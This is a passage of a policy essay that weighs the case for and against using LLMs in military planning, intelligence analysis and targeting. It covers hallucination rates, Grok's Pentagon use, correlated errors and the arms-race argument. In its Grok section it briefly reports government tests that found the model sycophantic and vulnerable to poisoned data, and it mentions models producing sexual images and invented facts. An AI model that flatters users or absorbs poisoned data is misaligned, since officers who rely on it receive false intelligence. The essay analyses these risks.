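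The letter uses Elon Musk's own words as evidence, including his descriptions of Grok as "very dumb" and "too compliant to user prompts". It also cites Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who confirmed to senators in September 2025 that AI the government buys must be truth-seeking and accurate.

This is weak as an argument about hallucination. Most of the new evidence in the letter concerns sexual images of women and children, which are a grave matter but not factual errors. The budget office's rule on risky systems also doesn't cover targeting. The Pentagon would presumably replace Grok with another LLM. In late 2025, Grok 4 gave fewer wrong answers on Omniscience than GPT-5 did, so replacing it with GPT-5 would not obviously have reduced false statements.

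The better reasons for singling out Grok are the government tests that reportedly found it sycophantic and unusually vulnerable to poisoned data. After those reports appeared, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said that political favouritism for Musk could not substitute for independent testing. The coalition's most useful demand is for disclosure, which applies equally to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude.

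### More reports than anyone can read

The simplest argument for using LLMs is that intelligence agencies collect far more than their analysts can read. Leaving reports unread also causes mistakes, because agencies can miss warnings in them. An LLM can search and summarise all of this material in many languages, so agencies should use one, provided that a person checks what it finds.

Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, describes an early success. In 2019, an operation called Sable Spear used AI to search public data for Chinese fentanyl traffickers. Compared with human analysts working alone, it found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious trade. Generative AI also wrote summaries of the evidence. These figures are weak evidence of accuracy because they count suspects, and a system that accused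 people at random would also produce more suspects. Bajak doesn't report how many were innocent.

However, even a system that is usually wrong can be valuable for searching. Suppose 20 of 100,000 intercepted messages matter, and an analyst has time to read 500. If the analyst picks messages at random, the chance of finding even one that matters is about 10%. If a model picks 500 that include 16 of the 20, the analyst will find those 16, although about 97% of the model's choices are useless. A keyword search would also do better than chance, so the model's real advantage would be smaller. The false leads only take up reading time, because the analyst reads the original messages. The danger is that someone will treat the model's selection as proof that the other 99,500 messages contain nothing important, when four of them matter.

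Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, gave similar advice in 2024. Because generative models hallucinate, he thought it was best to treat them as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of great insight but also prone to bias and fibs. He saw them mainly as assistants for finding "the needle in the needle stack", and insisted that analysts be able to show with absolute certainty where their information came from. Thousands of analysts were already using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of unclassified and commercially available data.

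Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer whom Bajak also quotes, doubts that more data solves the problem. He compares intelligence analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which somebody keeps stealing pieces and adding others from a different puzzle. A model that summarises all the collected intelligence will include the planted information in its summary.

Perry extends the case for speed to military planning. An LLM could draft several courses of action, play the enemy in a war game, or argue against a plan that junior officers are reluctant to criticise. In these tasks a false statement may do little harm, since a planner can reject a bad idea without finding out where it came from. But Perry also calls hallucinations "significant security risks" and warns that an invented supply shortage could send equipment to the wrong place. He expects a person to make every final decision.

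Perry is less convincing when he argues that human control is inherent in a chatbot, because a person writes the prompt and interprets the answer. The analyst who reported nuclear parts on the Chinese ship did both. The person who asks the question may make a false answer look official to officers who act on it without ever seeing the chat.

### Human error as the yardstick

Defenders also argue that critics expect LLMs to be perfect, although no military staff ever has been. People misidentify targets, forget to update databases and shoot down airliners. In their view, the right test is whether people with an LLM make fewer serious mistakes than people without one. If they do, defenders argue, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

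Perry applies the same reasoning to opacity. Critics object that nobody can trace how an LLM reached its answer, but officers often decide by instinct and construct the reasons afterwards, and nobody expects them to trace a decision through their neurons. Perry would judge officers and LLMs alike by whether they perform consistently and within acceptable margins of error, and would keep records so that investigators can trace mistakes later. But Linda Weissgold, the CIA's former deputy director for analysis, told Bajak that no president would accept "the black box just told me so" from an intelligence agency.

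Defenders are right to compare LLMs with people, and the comparison could well favour LLMs for some tasks. The dermatologists were more accurate with a retrieval system than alone, even though it misled some of them. The Minab strike, which press reports traced largely to an outdated database entry, is a reminder that the standard set by people is not high. But nobody has published such a comparison for intelligence reports or targets, so defenders can't yet claim that the military use of LLMs meets that standard.

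Errors can also do more harm when everyone makes them together, even if the average number of errors is the same. Suppose 100 analysts read the same message, and each has an independent 2% chance of taking "CP" for a command post when it means a checkpoint. On average, two will get it wrong, and the other 98 can correct them. Now suppose all 100 rely on one model that has the same 2% chance of error and gives everyone the same answer. The average is still two errors, but there is a 2% chance that all 100 analysts are wrong and none can correct the others. However, once somebody finds the model's mistake, a developer may be able to correct it for everyone at once.

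Falling error rates strengthen the case for use. Leading models more than halved their share of wrong answers on SimpleQA in about 16 months, and human analysts don't improve nearly that fast. This progress also makes old evidence on both sides less relevant. Perry's ranking of models, published in March 2026, uses 2024 test results for models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so it is as dated as Cummings's error rates. However, the total number of errors also depends on how much the models are used. If the error rate halves but staff ask four times as many questions, they receive twice as many false answers.

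### Rivals and the price of delay

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats adoption as a race. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes its demand that the United States build on its lead over its adversaries. Hegseth's argument comes down to this:

- Premise 1: Rivals such as China are adopting military AI too.
- Premise 2: In such a race, in his words, "speed wins".
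- Conclusion: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the last two lines from the memo. "Imperfect alignment" covers more than hallucination, but the reasoning also applies to false statements. Elise Annett, writing for the National Defense University, supports the second premise and expects differences in the quality and speed of decisions to be decisive.

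Speed is valuable only if the decision is right often enough. Perry, who wants faster planning, concedes that a flawed decision made instantly is still flawed. Participants in a debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* criticised the related assumption that leading in technology automatically brings a military advantage. If Chinese officers come to rely on intelligence that a model has invented, American officers gain nothing by doing the same.

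Inkstick, a foreign policy magazine, objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the forces adopt new technology, not by how reliable it is. An office that reports its adoption rate every month has much more reason to give all its staff a chatbot than to find out how often the answers are wrong.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds the historical reply that competition does not make standards impossible. The first risk analyses for nuclear systems, and the limits on acceptable risk that grew out of them, date from the Cold War, when the rivalry was at least as dangerous as today's. Governments have not agreed on any such limits for AI, and the paper argues that AI companies have filled the gap with risk tolerances skewed by a supposed arms race.

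The rivalry argument is strongest where delay is dangerous and mistakes do little harm, as in defending a network against an automated attack. It is weak where an hour's delay does little harm, as with the report on the Chinese ship. Officials lost nothing important by rechecking that report, and if they had skipped the check to stay ahead of China, they might have caused a clash with China over cargo that didn't exist.

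### The two sides at each level of use

Matching the tool to the task is the one principle nearly everybody in this debate accepts, and the armed forces were already applying it before GenAI.mil. The US Space Force paused its use of generative AI in September 2023, and the Navy's chief information officer judged commercial models useful in general but "not recommended for operational use cases", as Axios' *AI hits trust hurdles with U.S. military* reported in 2024. An engineer at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton said at the time that the Pentagon's options ranged from low-stakes office support to uses that directly affect troops in combat.

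There is little disagreement about using LLMs for office work. Cummings lists translation, brainstorming and back-office tasks among the benefits of generative AI, and Perry finds LLMs already useful for routine staff work. Public Citizen's coalition objects to Grok even for office work, but not to LLMs in general. The remaining disagreement is about paperwork in which an error could injure someone. Cummings would keep generative AI out of any system whose failure could directly or indirectly injure people. Read literally, this rule covers software that summarises aircraft maintenance records. A defender of such software would answer that a mechanic can check its figures against the manual.

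In intelligence analysis, both sides want every claim to be traceable to a source. Mulchandani made this a condition of use, and Amodei thinks Claude is already good enough at analysis to be worth supplying for it. Shanahan's "not ready for prime time" suggests more caution. The dispute is mainly about whether people will check the sources. It is hard to object to a model that finds documents for an analyst to read, but a model that writes the finding is safe only if busy people open the documents it cites. An agency could settle much of the dispute by recording how often they do.

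The two camps disagree most about whether a model should recommend targets. Cummings considers generative AI unready for weapons even "as an assistive tool", and Khlaaf sees little difference between recommending a target and attacking it. Perry would allow a model to recommend targets as long as a commander decides. Amodei's two exceptions don't exclude that use, and the Pentagon has told a court that Grok already helps with targeting. Both camps accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and that a person should be able to stop the strike. They disagree about how many errors that person will catch, which the Pentagon could measure.

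The two sides are closer than they appear on whether an LLM should control the weapon itself. Cummings, Khlaaf, Amodei and Shanahan all reject this with today's models, and Parnell denied that the Pentagon wants weapons without human involvement. Michael wants machines that can fire by themselves at missiles and drones, but his examples don't need an LLM. Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on who should set the limit and whether to write it into a contract. Their court case is therefore about a use that both said publicly they did not want. Neither objected to LLMs recommending targets for people to approve.
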